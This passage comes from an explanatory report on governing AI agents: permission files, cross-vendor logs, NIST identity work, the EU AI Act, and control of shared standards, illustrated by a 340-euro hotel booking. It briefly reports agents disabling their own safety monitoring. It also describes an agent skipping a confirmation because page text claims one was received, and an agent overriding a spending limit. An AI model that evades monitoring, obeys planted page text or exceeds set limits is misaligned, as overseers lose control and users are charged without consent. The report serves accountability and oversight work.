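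Legislators can choose a different balance, as the EU has for bank accounts. Its payment rules require banks to let licensed companies read an account or start a payment if the customer consents. The bank can't refuse just because it would prefer customers to use its own app, but the company has to identify itself to the bank. No general rule of this kind covers shops or hotels. The Personal Agent Protocol offers a similar exchange of identification for access, but only to companies that choose to take part.

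Until such a rule exists, a hotel that wants its permission file to bind anyone should refer to it in the terms guests accept when they open an account. The terms could require any agent a guest uses to follow the file. A "MUST NOT" in the file would then be part of a contract with the guest, but not with the agent's vendor. The hotel should keep dated copies, because a guest who agreed in January may not be bound by a ban added in June. It should also put the most important rules in the terms, where guests can read them before accepting. Few guests will open a JSON file, and a court may hesitate to hold them to a rule that only their agent had seen.

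## Using declarations to supervise agents from several vendors

A hotel that puts its rules into a guest's contract still has to prove that the guest's agent broke them. An employer investigating an expensive booking or a regulator handling many complaints has the same problem. All three may be dealing with agents from several vendors, each with its own settings and way of recording what its agents did.

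### Comparing, replaying and withdrawing permissions

An auditor might want to know which of a company's agents may spend more than 300 euros without approval. One vendor's product has a spending limit in euros, another has a switch labelled "purchases", and a third offers low, medium and high autonomy. To compare them, the auditor first has to find out what the switch and the autonomy levels allow. If all the vendors exported their settings in a shared vocabulary, a program could list the agents that are allowed to spend more than the company's limit and repeat the check after every update.

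Such a list covers only declared permissions, and an agent may have access to much more. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that agents running under an employee's own account have broad access and can impersonate the employee. A 300-euro limit offers little protection if the agent can open a file containing the company's card number, so the auditor also has to check which credentials each agent can reach.

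A security team can use declarations to replay a decision, which means evaluating a logged request again under the policy that applied at the time. If the travel department lowers its cap from 500 to 300 euros after a complaint about a 340-euro booking, an investigator who replays the request under the new policy will get a refusal and could wrongly conclude that the decision point malfunctioned. The team needs the old policy, the old combining rule and every fact the decision point received, including any running totals. If the replay produces the logged decision, the decision point probably worked, and the fault is in the rule, the facts or what happened after the decision.

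Only the decision point's part can be replayed this way. An AI model given the same task again may pick a different hotel, so a replay can't show why the agent chose this one.

Withdrawing a permission everywhere at once is harder than it sounds, because the permission may exist in several places. Suppose the company removes "book" from its central policy:

| Where the agent's permission is | When bookings stop |
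|---|---|
| A gateway that reuses each decision for five seconds | Within five seconds |
| A hotel group that checks only a token's signature and expiry date | Up to an hour later, with a one-hour token |
| A fixed access key that someone copied into the agent's settings | When someone replaces the key |

In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. A company can revoke only the tokens it knows about, so it needs a list of every service where its agents have one. After withdrawing a permission, the company should also have each agent attempt a dummy booking and measure how long it takes to get a refusal.

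### Who failed when the agent paid 340 euros?

An employee's agent books a hotel room for 340 euros. The employee has set a limit of 300, the employer's policy allows up to 500, and the hotel's permission file requires a person to confirm each booking. The employee complains, and the employer wants to know who is responsible.

The employer's decision point logged "allow", which was correct under the employer's own rule. But if any refusal wins, the agent should not have booked the room, because the price exceeded the traveller's limit. To find out what went wrong, the investigator needs records from several parties:

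| Record | Who normally has it | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller's grant, with its date | The agent's vendor | Whether the limit was 300 that day, and whether it included tax |
| The employer's policy and combining rule at the time | The employer | Whether the 500-euro cap could override the traveller's limit |
| The hotel's permission file at the time | The hotel, and the vendor if it saved a copy | Whether the hotel required confirmation |
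| The request to the decision point and the answer | The employer | Which facts and rules the decision point used |
| The confirmation, with the text on the screen | The agent's vendor | Whether the traveller approved, and at what price |
| The submitted form and the charge | The hotel and the payment company | What the agent booked and what it cost |

Different findings point to different parties:

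| What the records show | Who probably failed |
|---|---|
| The traveller's limit never reached the decision point | Whoever had agreed to pass it on, either the vendor or the employer |
| The decision point refused, but the agent booked anyway | Whoever runs the enforcement point |
| The limit excluded tax, and 40 euros of the price was tax | Nobody, as far as the limit is concerned |
| The traveller confirmed a screen showing 340 euros | Probably nobody |
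| The traveller confirmed 300 euros, and the hotel then added a charge | The hotel, if it had not disclosed the charge |
| Nobody confirmed the booking | The agent's vendor, if it had promised to follow the hotel's file |

The fourth row is debatable. A traveller who confirms a 340-euro booking has arguably waived the limit for that booking, but some people set a limit because they expect to be tempted to exceed it. The traveller's declaration should specify whether a confirmation can override the limit.

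A logged confirmation doesn't prove that anyone read the screen. NIST warns that frequent requests lead to consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" just to keep the agent working. The vendor could log what the screen showed and how long it was open. If the traveller approved 340 euros after half a second, they probably didn't read the screen, and the employer has reason to review its approval process even if the traveller is formally responsible.

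### What one common record would show

Suppose all the systems involved used a common format for records of important actions. The agent's record of this booking might look like this, with invented field names:

```json
{
  "task": "trip-7f3a",
  "time": "2026-12-03T14:02:11Z",
  "agent": "hotel-booker",
  "acting_for": "traveller-18",
  "action": "book",
  "total": {"amount": "340.00", "currency": "EUR", "includes_tax": true},
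  "rules_checked": [
    {"from": "employer", "version": "12", "result": "allow"},
    {"from": "hotel", "version": "2026-12-01", "result": "confirm"}
  ],
  "confirmation": null,
  "outcome": "submitted"
}
```

The record shows two failures. The traveller's limit is missing from the list of rules, so nothing compared the price with it. The agent also submitted the form without a confirmation, although it had read the hotel's rule. The vendor is responsible for the missing confirmation if it had promised to follow such files. The investigator still has to find out whether the vendor or the employer was supposed to include the limit. The hotel could not have noticed either failure from the form it received.

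Now suppose each party logs in its own format:

| Log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent's vendor | `15:02 run 7f3a submit_form ok` |
| Employer's gateway | `14:02:09 PERMIT svc-travel book 34000` |
| Hotel | `14:04:02 POST /book Chrome total=340.00` |

The vendor uses local time, the gateway records prices in cents, and the hotel's clock is two minutes fast. The gateway entry names `svc-travel`, an account that all the company's travel agents share, so it doesn't identify the traveller. NIST criticises shared credentials because they leave gaps in accountability.

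An investigator could probably match these entries by hand if there were only one booking. But a large employer whose agents make 600 bookings in a ten-hour day averages one a minute. If the clocks can differ by up to two minutes in either direction, about four other bookings fall within the same window, and some may have the same corporate rate. A shared task number would let the investigator match the entries without guessing.

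The most important gap, which is harder to repair, is that none of the three entries includes a confirmation. That could mean that nobody asked the traveller to confirm, or that this vendor doesn't log confirmations. In the common record, `null` has an agreed meaning, so the investigator can tell these cases apart.

### Research on identifying agents and keeping logs

Alan Chan and colleagues were working on these problems before most current agent protocols existed. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses three ways to learn what agents are doing: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In the hotel case, an identifier would have shown the hotel that an agent was booking, monitoring might have stopped the payment, and a log would help explain it afterwards.

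In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues argue that agents need shared systems outside themselves, much as the web relies on HTTPS for secure connections. These systems would link actions to the people or companies behind them, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and remedy harm. For the traveller, a remedy might be a quick way to cancel the room before the hotel charges for it.

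*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) calls on governments to support standards under which an agent identifies itself and the developer accountable for it. Few agents do anything like this yet.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an unregistered agent by placing a canary, a distinctive piece of content, where the agent will read it. The agent's vendor can then search its records for the canary and find the account behind the agent. If an unknown agent floods a hotel with booking forms, for example, the hotel could put an unusual phrase on the booking page and ask likely vendors to search their records for it.

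Canaries based on particular words worked almost perfectly in tests on real agents when owners weren't trying to hide. For owners who are, the researchers designed canaries based on meaning, which survive paraphrasing, and report that filtering them out makes the agent worse at its task. The method still needs a vendor that keeps logs and is willing to search them. Someone who runs an open-source model on a private computer could ignore a request to search.

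*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says a full activity log contains the prompts, outside information such as web pages, the model's reasoning and planned actions, and the actions it took. The inputs and outputs of filters and other software around the model can also help explain an incident. The web pages could be decisive in the 340-euro case. If the hotel's page contained the words "your confirmation has already been received", the agent may have skipped the question because it believed them.

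The record of the model's reasoning can also help. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), which is about benchmark tests, points out that an agent's intent often appears in this record before the agent takes any visible action. An investigator might find that the agent had noticed the 300-euro limit but decided that a sold-out city justified an exception, which is a different problem from never having received the limit.

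Such logs contain private information, so *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests putting redacted versions in incident reports and giving investigators fuller versions if a case warrants further investigation. It also suggests keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. The hotel agent's 90-day retention period may be too short, because a traveller who notices the charge on a quarterly expense statement could complain on day 100, after the vendor has deleted the logs.

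Reports also need common categories. If one vendor files the 340-euro booking under "spending limit exceeded", another under "unwanted purchase" and a third under "customer complaint", a regulator can't tell whether three products share a fault. The category should describe what happened, and a separate field should record the cause, because vendors will often report an incident before they know why it occurred.

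### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has raised many of the same questions, but its answers are at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to link an action to the person who authorised it. They proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing standards such as OAuth to agents. Later that month, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

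The concept paper drew more than 600 responses. In one, which Kotz summarises, two industry coalitions argued that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility after a failure. They asked for durable logs that distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. That distinction would have helped in the 340-euro case, where the employer's gateway recorded only a shared account.

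NIST's August post draws on these responses and recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October. The demonstration project was still only planned when *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) announced a November conference talk about it.

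The project will at first cover agents inside companies, not external agents from untrusted sources. So it could help the employer link its gateway's log to a particular traveller, but not help the hotel work out whose agent is visiting. NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are the harder problem, because a business has little control over their identities.

None of this is binding, but Pillsbury, a law firm, points out that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and buyers require. A company can put a logging requirement in its contract with an agent's vendor without waiting for a regulation.

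### Logging and oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains binding duties, but they apply to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

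A hotel-booking agent isn't normally high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness usually is. If it is, 90 days is too short a time to keep its logs.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 postponed the deadline for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. The human oversight duties themselves are unchanged. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary its research service updated in October 2026. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that they mainly gave Brussels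 more time.

Since August 2026, a transparency duty in Article 50 has required that people be able to find out that they are dealing with an AI system. This may help a receptionist who gets a message from a guest's agent, but it is of little use to a server that receives a booking form.

Even after 2027, investigators may be unable to combine logs from different vendors, because the Act doesn't prescribe a common format. Two vendors could both keep logs for six months and describe the same action in incompatible terms. The Act's duty to report serious incidents won't cover ordinary mistakes, like an agent spending 40 euros too much, because it applies to events such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights.

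### Do shared logs matter more than a shared rule language?

The 340-euro case suggests that investigators can work with rules written in different formats. The employer can replay its policy in Cedar and read the hotel's rule in JSON without losing any information. The investigator lacks a common task number, the traveller's limit and a clear entry about the confirmation, none of which a shared rule language would supply by itself.

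Logs can also expose harm that the rules allowed. If a distracted traveller confirms a 290-euro room for the wrong month, the agent that books it has complied with all three declarations. Comparing the declarations would not reveal the mistake, but comparing the traveller's request with the submitted form would. Agents can also treat an ordinary instruction as permission for something nobody meant to allow. Two did so when they weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

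*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to record their own activity in detail, which few human employees would tolerate. But agents work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary monitoring, so people will mostly read these records after something has gone wrong. A rule that blocks the payment therefore protects the traveller better than even a detailed record of it.

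Logs can also be unreliable, because the vendor writes them and may be the party at fault. Tamper-proof storage can show that nobody changed an entry later, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. The employer's gateway and the hotel's server are useful checks because the vendor doesn't control them.

Collecting agents' logs also creates a privacy risk. *Visibility into AI Agents* considers what its measures would mean for privacy and the concentration of power, and both concerns apply to travel. A complete log may show where people sleep, with whom, and which medical needs they mentioned to the hotel. A company that collected such logs from many vendors would know a great deal about people who had never dealt with it. Vendors would avoid much of this by sharing only a short record of each booking or payment, in a common format, and handing over the full log only when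 an investigator needs it.

Standardizing either logs or rules requires a shared vocabulary. A regulator can't count bookings if one vendor records `book` and another records `submit_form`, and an auditor can't compare spending limits if one includes tax and the other doesn't. Agreeing on a few actions and units would help with both. After that, an employer with limited bargaining power should probably ask its vendors for common action records before a common rule language, because it can enforce a spending cap at its own gateway in any language but has no way to recover a confirmation that a vendor never logged.

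## Choosing a standard without depending on one company

An employer that persuades its vendors to use a common format still has to decide whose format to use. The choice matters most when the employer wants to leave a vendor. Customers are locked in when they would prefer another vendor but stay because switching is too expensive. A shared format can make switching less expensive, but it can also make everyone dependent on whoever controls the format.

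### How a shared format can free customers or trap them

Suppose a company would need 400 hours to replace one of its agent vendors, including 100 for rewriting and testing permissions. If the new vendor's product can read the old permission files, the company avoids most of those 100 hours. It still needs the other 300 for work such as connecting its systems and training staff. The user histories that agents keep also make switching harder, according to *AI agents* (2026), an opinion from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. A shared permission format therefore removes one obstacle to switching, which may not be the largest.

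In 1985, Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro studied products, such as telephones, that become more valuable as more people use compatible ones. If all products are compatible, a small firm's customers benefit from the whole network, so the firm can compete on price and quality. They found that firms with small networks therefore tend to want compatibility, while firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist it, even when it would benefit society as a whole. When a market leader does offer a shared format, customers have reason to ask what advantage it expects to keep.

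Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in the same year that an entire industry can get stuck with a worse standard. Even if every firm prefers a better format, a firm that switches alone loses compatibility with the rest, so firms that are unsure what the others want may all wait. A hotel that writes its rules in a format every agent reads can easily change vendors. But if one company controls that format, the hotel still depends on that company, because changing formats is hard.

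### Twenty converters or ten

Suppose five vendors each have their own permission format. A company that wants to move rules from any vendor to any other needs a converter for each direction between each pair, or 5 × 4 = 20 converters. With a common format, each vendor needs one converter into it and one out of it, or 5 × 2 = 10. For $n$ vendors, the numbers are $n(n-1)$ and $2n$. With three vendors, both methods need six converters, but with ten, a common format cuts the number from 90 to 20.

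This count assumes that the common format covers everything the vendors' products can do. Suppose one vendor adds a private field that makes its agent ask again if a price has changed. Other vendors' software ignores the field. To preserve its effect, someone has to write four extra translations, one for each of the other vendors:

| Vendors with private extensions | Converters and extra translations |
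|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 5 | 30 |

Three such vendors bring the total above the original 20. This comparison slightly overstates the work, because translating one field takes less effort than translating a whole format. But some fields, like the bans that disappear when a team converts its rules for the coding agent Crush, have no equivalent elsewhere, so more converters can't preserve them.

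Before signing a contract, a buyer can find out how much a vendor's extensions matter by loading its rules into a second vendor's product and repeating its test actions there. Any difference in the results points to a rule that the buyer would have to rewrite if it left the first vendor.

### Six places where control can sit

An open licence allows anyone to copy and implement a format. A company can still control how the format works in practice:

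| Control point | What its controller can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Leave out a term, so that nobody can state the rule | The shared training opt-out has no term for search |
| Defaults | Decide the outcome for everyone who writes no rule | Microsoft will permit grounding unless the site owner changes the setting |
| Registry of recognised agents | Decide which agents sites trust | Cloudflare's list of signed agents |
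| Conformance test | Decide which products count as compatible | A future official test for ODRL evaluators |
| Hosted decision service | Change its price or how it works | Amazon's gateway for Cedar policies |
| Payment step | Refuse or charge for a purchase that the rules allow | OpenAI's shopping protocol, which merchants must apply to join |

A conformance test is a set of files with the expected result for each. If the standard is ambiguous, whoever writes the test also decides which reading is correct. For example, two research teams have defined ODRL in ways that can lead to opposite results for the same action. If either team wrote the official test, the other team's evaluator would fail it.

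A hosted decision service can lock in customers even if its rule language is open. A company can move its Cedar policies from Amazon's service to another because Cedar is open source. But the policies may rely on running totals, approvals and logs that another component stores. The company should check that it can export that data too, and that its enforcement points can send authorization requests to a different decision point, for example through AuthZEN.

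### Can four companies settle the opt-out format?

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to honour a shared way for sites to refuse AI training, which is a test of how much a standards body's approval matters. Cooper, who heads the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argues that approval may matter little. Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF, but it could become the de facto standard if the largest companies support it and site owners change their robots.txt files to match.

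Kelley's format would then have the advantage of an installed base, as Farrell and Saloner described. Even if the IETF produced a better format, it would have to persuade the owners of all those sites to edit their files again.

The four companies have only weak control over the text of the refusal, though. It takes two or three lines, any AI company can read it without asking permission, and an owner can add the IETF's `Content-Usage` lines to the same file. But each company still controls how those lines affect its own products. Google treats a refusal of training as a refusal of some grounding too, which affects a hotel far more than the spelling of the group's name.

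A competition authority can regulate that effect directly. In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having strategic market status in search, which lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from its generative AI, including the AI features in Search. For those features, publishers must be able to withhold individual pages or directories from grounding.

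Google told the CMA that it could build page-level controls in nine months, but that Google and publishers would suffer if the industry settled on a different standard. It also argued that requiring the controls to be automatable, interoperable or fast-acting would be disproportionate. The final rule requires the grounding controls to be "effective and efficient", and the CMA will consider changing the rule if other industry standards emerge.

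Google's warning is reasonable, because a format that only Google reads would be one more setting for publishers to learn. But Google has a lot of influence over which standard the industry chooses. Less than five months after the decision, it backed a shared format that doesn't cover AI answers in Search.

Publishers who object to that influence can't argue about it at length in the IETF group. In *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, Nottingham (2026) announced on 25 November, for the group's two chairs, that they would treat sustained antitrust arguments as out of scope and disruptive. Participants may still say briefly that antitrust rules keep them out of a discussion, and they can take concerns to the IETF's lawyers. The chairs have a point, because engineers can't decide legal claims. But the decision leaves the question of market power to authorities such as the CMA, which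 can act against a company but don't write the standard.

### Is Cloudflare a gatekeeper for agents?

Web Bot Auth lets a site check who signed an agent's request, but someone still has to decide which signers deserve access. Cloudflare helps its customers decide by classifying some agents as "signed agents". Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists the first signed agents from outside the company: ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

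Critics object to one company keeping the list. The blogger positiveblue, in *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, calls the system "a wolf in sheep's clothing" and argues that developers shouldn't have to apply to a single company for access to the web. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, considers the signatures "a real standard" that solves a real problem, but thinks Cloudflare has protected its business from competitors by making itself the arbiter. Guests on a podcast from the technology network TWiT worried that Cloudflare could become the universal certificate authority for agents, the one body whose approval every agent needs.

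Cloudflare's best answer to concerns about depending on one company is a registry format that anyone can use to publish a list of agents and their keys. In a published Cloudflare demonstration, a web server checks several such lists. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare expects site owners to choose which agents to trust, get lists from third parties and take their settings with them if they move to a competing network. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* promises tools for the open internet, "not just inside a single platform".

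This answers part of the criticism, because an agent that Cloudflare leaves out can appear on someone else's list. But a hotel that uses Cloudflare and never changes its settings will rely on Cloudflare's judgement. It is also easier for the developer of a new agent to persuade Cloudflare than to persuade thousands of hotels to import another list. So even with an open format, Cloudflare's defaults give it considerable power.

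Cloudflare also has a conflict of interest because it decides the status of companies it competes with. It sells Browser Rendering, which runs remote browsers for automated tasks, and put it in the same category as Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which sell similar services. This is a problem even if Cloudflare has treated them all fairly. Published criteria and an independent appeal would reduce the problem without taking away a service that many small sites need.

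### Who votes in the Agentic AI Foundation?

Companies often move a standard to a foundation to show that they no longer control it. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The launch announcement lists three founding projects: Anthropic's MCP, Block's goose, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents.

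The most influential members are the eight in the Platinum tier: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has a guaranteed seat on the governing board and full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Platinum membership costs $350,000, but the tier is full. The foundation would charge a hotel company with fewer than 100 employees $10,000 to join the Silver tier, or $5,000 if it already belonged to the Linux Foundation. Associate members have no vote or board representation.

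The board also appointed a technical committee with one representative from each Platinum member. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. If someone proposed a rival to MCP, Anthropic would have a seat on the committee reviewing it.

In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new members, including American Express, JPMorgan Chase and Huawei. *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair* (Salivio, 2026) puts the total at 146 and notes that the new chair is an executive at Amazon Web Services. The eight companies with guaranteed seats made up about 5% of the membership.

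Each project has its own process for changes, so the eight companies don't vote on every MCP label. They also compete, so Amazon has good reason to stop OpenAI from bending a standard in its favour. That competition helps a hotel less where the companies' interests agree. Most of them sell AI models, agents or the infrastructure agents run on, so they gain if sites admit agents easily. A hotel might want stricter defaults, and none of the eight has much reason to argue for them.

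The foundation's executive director, Mazin Gilbert, argues in the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* that the alternative is worse because "fragmented, proprietary approaches don't scale". The hotel could instead take part in the IETF, where anyone can join a working group's mailing list for free. But at a July meeting about agent protocols, the chairs said the IETF effort could refer to, but not direct, the Linux Foundation's work on MCP and A2A, according to IETF minutes (2026).

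### Backing several payment protocols at once

In shopping, the same companies appear on several protocols' lists of supporters, so a long list may not mean that a protocol is safe to adopt. Stripe developed ACP with OpenAI and is helping to develop the Personal Agent Protocol. PPC Land reports that Stripe also belongs to the coalition behind Google's competing UCP and sits on the council that steers it. Walmart and Shopify support both UCP and the Personal Agent Protocol, and Walmart has also tried ACP. Visa backs UCP and has its own protocol for proving an agent's identity, and its logo appeared at the Personal Agent Protocol's release.

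This makes sense for a payment company, which wants to process the purchase whichever protocol becomes standard. A small hotel can't easily do the same, because it would have to build and maintain a connection to each one. The hotel therefore can't infer much from Stripe's support about which protocol will last.

Actual use is a better guide. In May 2026, four months after UCP's launch, a scan of more than 3 million sites found it on only 26. Early results for ACP weren't encouraging either. Shoppers reportedly bought about a third as often through Walmart's checkout inside ChatGPT as through ordinary links to Walmart's own site.

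The two protocols also differ in how a merchant joins. Under UCP, the merchant publishes a file on its own site describing what agents can do there. ACP has an open-source licence, so a merchant can implement it for free, but to sell through ChatGPT it must apply to a programme, submit its product catalogue and be approved.

### What happened when Meta closed an open interface

WhatsApp shows why companies worry about access that depends on another company's goodwill. Schrepel (2026) recounts in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* that Meta opened WhatsApp's business interface to companies of all sizes in 2022. Several AI assistants, including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, later became available through it. From November 2024 to mid-October 2025, Meta charged nothing for their replies to users' questions.

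In January 2026 Meta barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, leaving only its own. It later offered access for a fee, but the European Commission found that this had the same effect as the ban. In June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the conditions that applied before the ban. The order covers free replies and can last up to three years while the investigation continues, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Schrepel points out that the order leaves open what fee Meta could lawfully charge.

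WhatsApp's interface is a private service, so it is only partly comparable to a standard. Nobody can withdraw a published format with an open licence in this way. But a company can close or start charging for a registry, a decision service or a payment programme, and a customer would still lose access to that service despite having a copy of the format.

### The case for a common format led by large companies

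Separate formats are no safer, despite these risks. The vendor of a private permission file controls its vocabulary, defaults and evaluation, and can change all of them in the next update. A company that uses three coding agents, each with its own format, depends on three vendors in this way. Even if eight companies dominate a shared format, each has less control over it than a vendor has over its own private format.

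Separate formats are especially hard on small sites. A large hotel chain can negotiate with each AI company, while a small one has to block agents, admit them all, or study every vendor's documentation. A report published by the RFC Editor describes the same problem in AI training. Participants who disagreed about the training quickly agreed that the lack of coordination was harming everyone, and one said that "no one is better off".

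Wolters Kluwer warns that, without shared and openly governed formats, new middlemen may build businesses on opt-outs by charging AI crawlers for access on publishers' behalf. A small publisher might welcome the income, but it would then depend on the middleman.

Users can also get stuck with one company's assistant. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, points out that people may distrust how their assistant handles data but find that a better one can't access their calendar. In July the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services access to Android features that Google's own services use. Bologa supports opening phones to rivals but wants clear limits, because a new assistant also gets access to private information. She wants regulators to test companies' security objections and be prepared to accept the good ones. A shared permission language could help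 by letting users give a new assistant the same limits as the old one.

### Do shared formats help customers switch?

The best evidence about switching suppliers comes from older markets. Until 1993, American businesses had to give up their toll-free numbers if they changed telephone company. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T reduced its profit margins on contracts that included toll-free services once customers could keep their numbers. Easier switching can therefore benefit even customers who stay, because companies have a reason to lower prices to keep them.

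Unlike a phone number, however, a permission file may not work the same way with every company. Most agent formats are also too new to have had much effect on switching. UCP is on 26 sites, so hardly any merchant could have used it to change partners.

Competition authorities nevertheless expect shared formats to help competition, provided nobody dominates them. In March 2026 the CMA said that strong interoperability standards, among other things, would help consumers switch between agents. The Autorité de la concurrence reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the market for AI agents. It says common standards could benefit competition, but warns that newcomers may have to follow standards they had no part in writing.

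The French authority recommends that users be able to change agents without losing significant information or functionality. It also recommends that companies develop shopping standards through open processes that no dominant company controls. Its opinion is advisory, so companies can ignore these recommendations unless doing so would break competition law or another rule.

### Questions for a buyer or regulator

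| Question | Case behind it | A reassuring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do our rules work in another vendor's product? | Private extensions and the converter count | Both products give the same results on our test actions |
| Who can add a missing term? | The training opt-out without a term for search | Site owners can propose and decide on terms too |
| What happens if we write no rule? | Microsoft's default for grounding | The standard sets one default for every product |
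| Who decides which agents are recognised? | Cloudflare's signed agents | Published criteria, an appeal, and a choice of lists |
| Who wrote the conformance test? | Conflicting ODRL definitions | Several competing developers agreed on the expected results |
| Who has a guaranteed vote? | The Agentic AI Foundation | Site owners and users have seats as well as vendors |
| Who uses it today, and which version? | UCP's 26 sites; Shopify's outdated Personal Agent Protocol files | Named products that we can test ourselves |
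| Can someone close or charge for a service we need? | WhatsApp's business interface | A contract fixes the price and a long notice period |
| Do we need approval to make a sale? | ACP's merchant programme | Any shop that meets published conditions can join |

A hotel or small employer can test its rules in a second product and ask for a notice period in the contract. It has little influence over who sits on a foundation's board or which agents a large network recognises, so competition authorities should concentrate on those questions.
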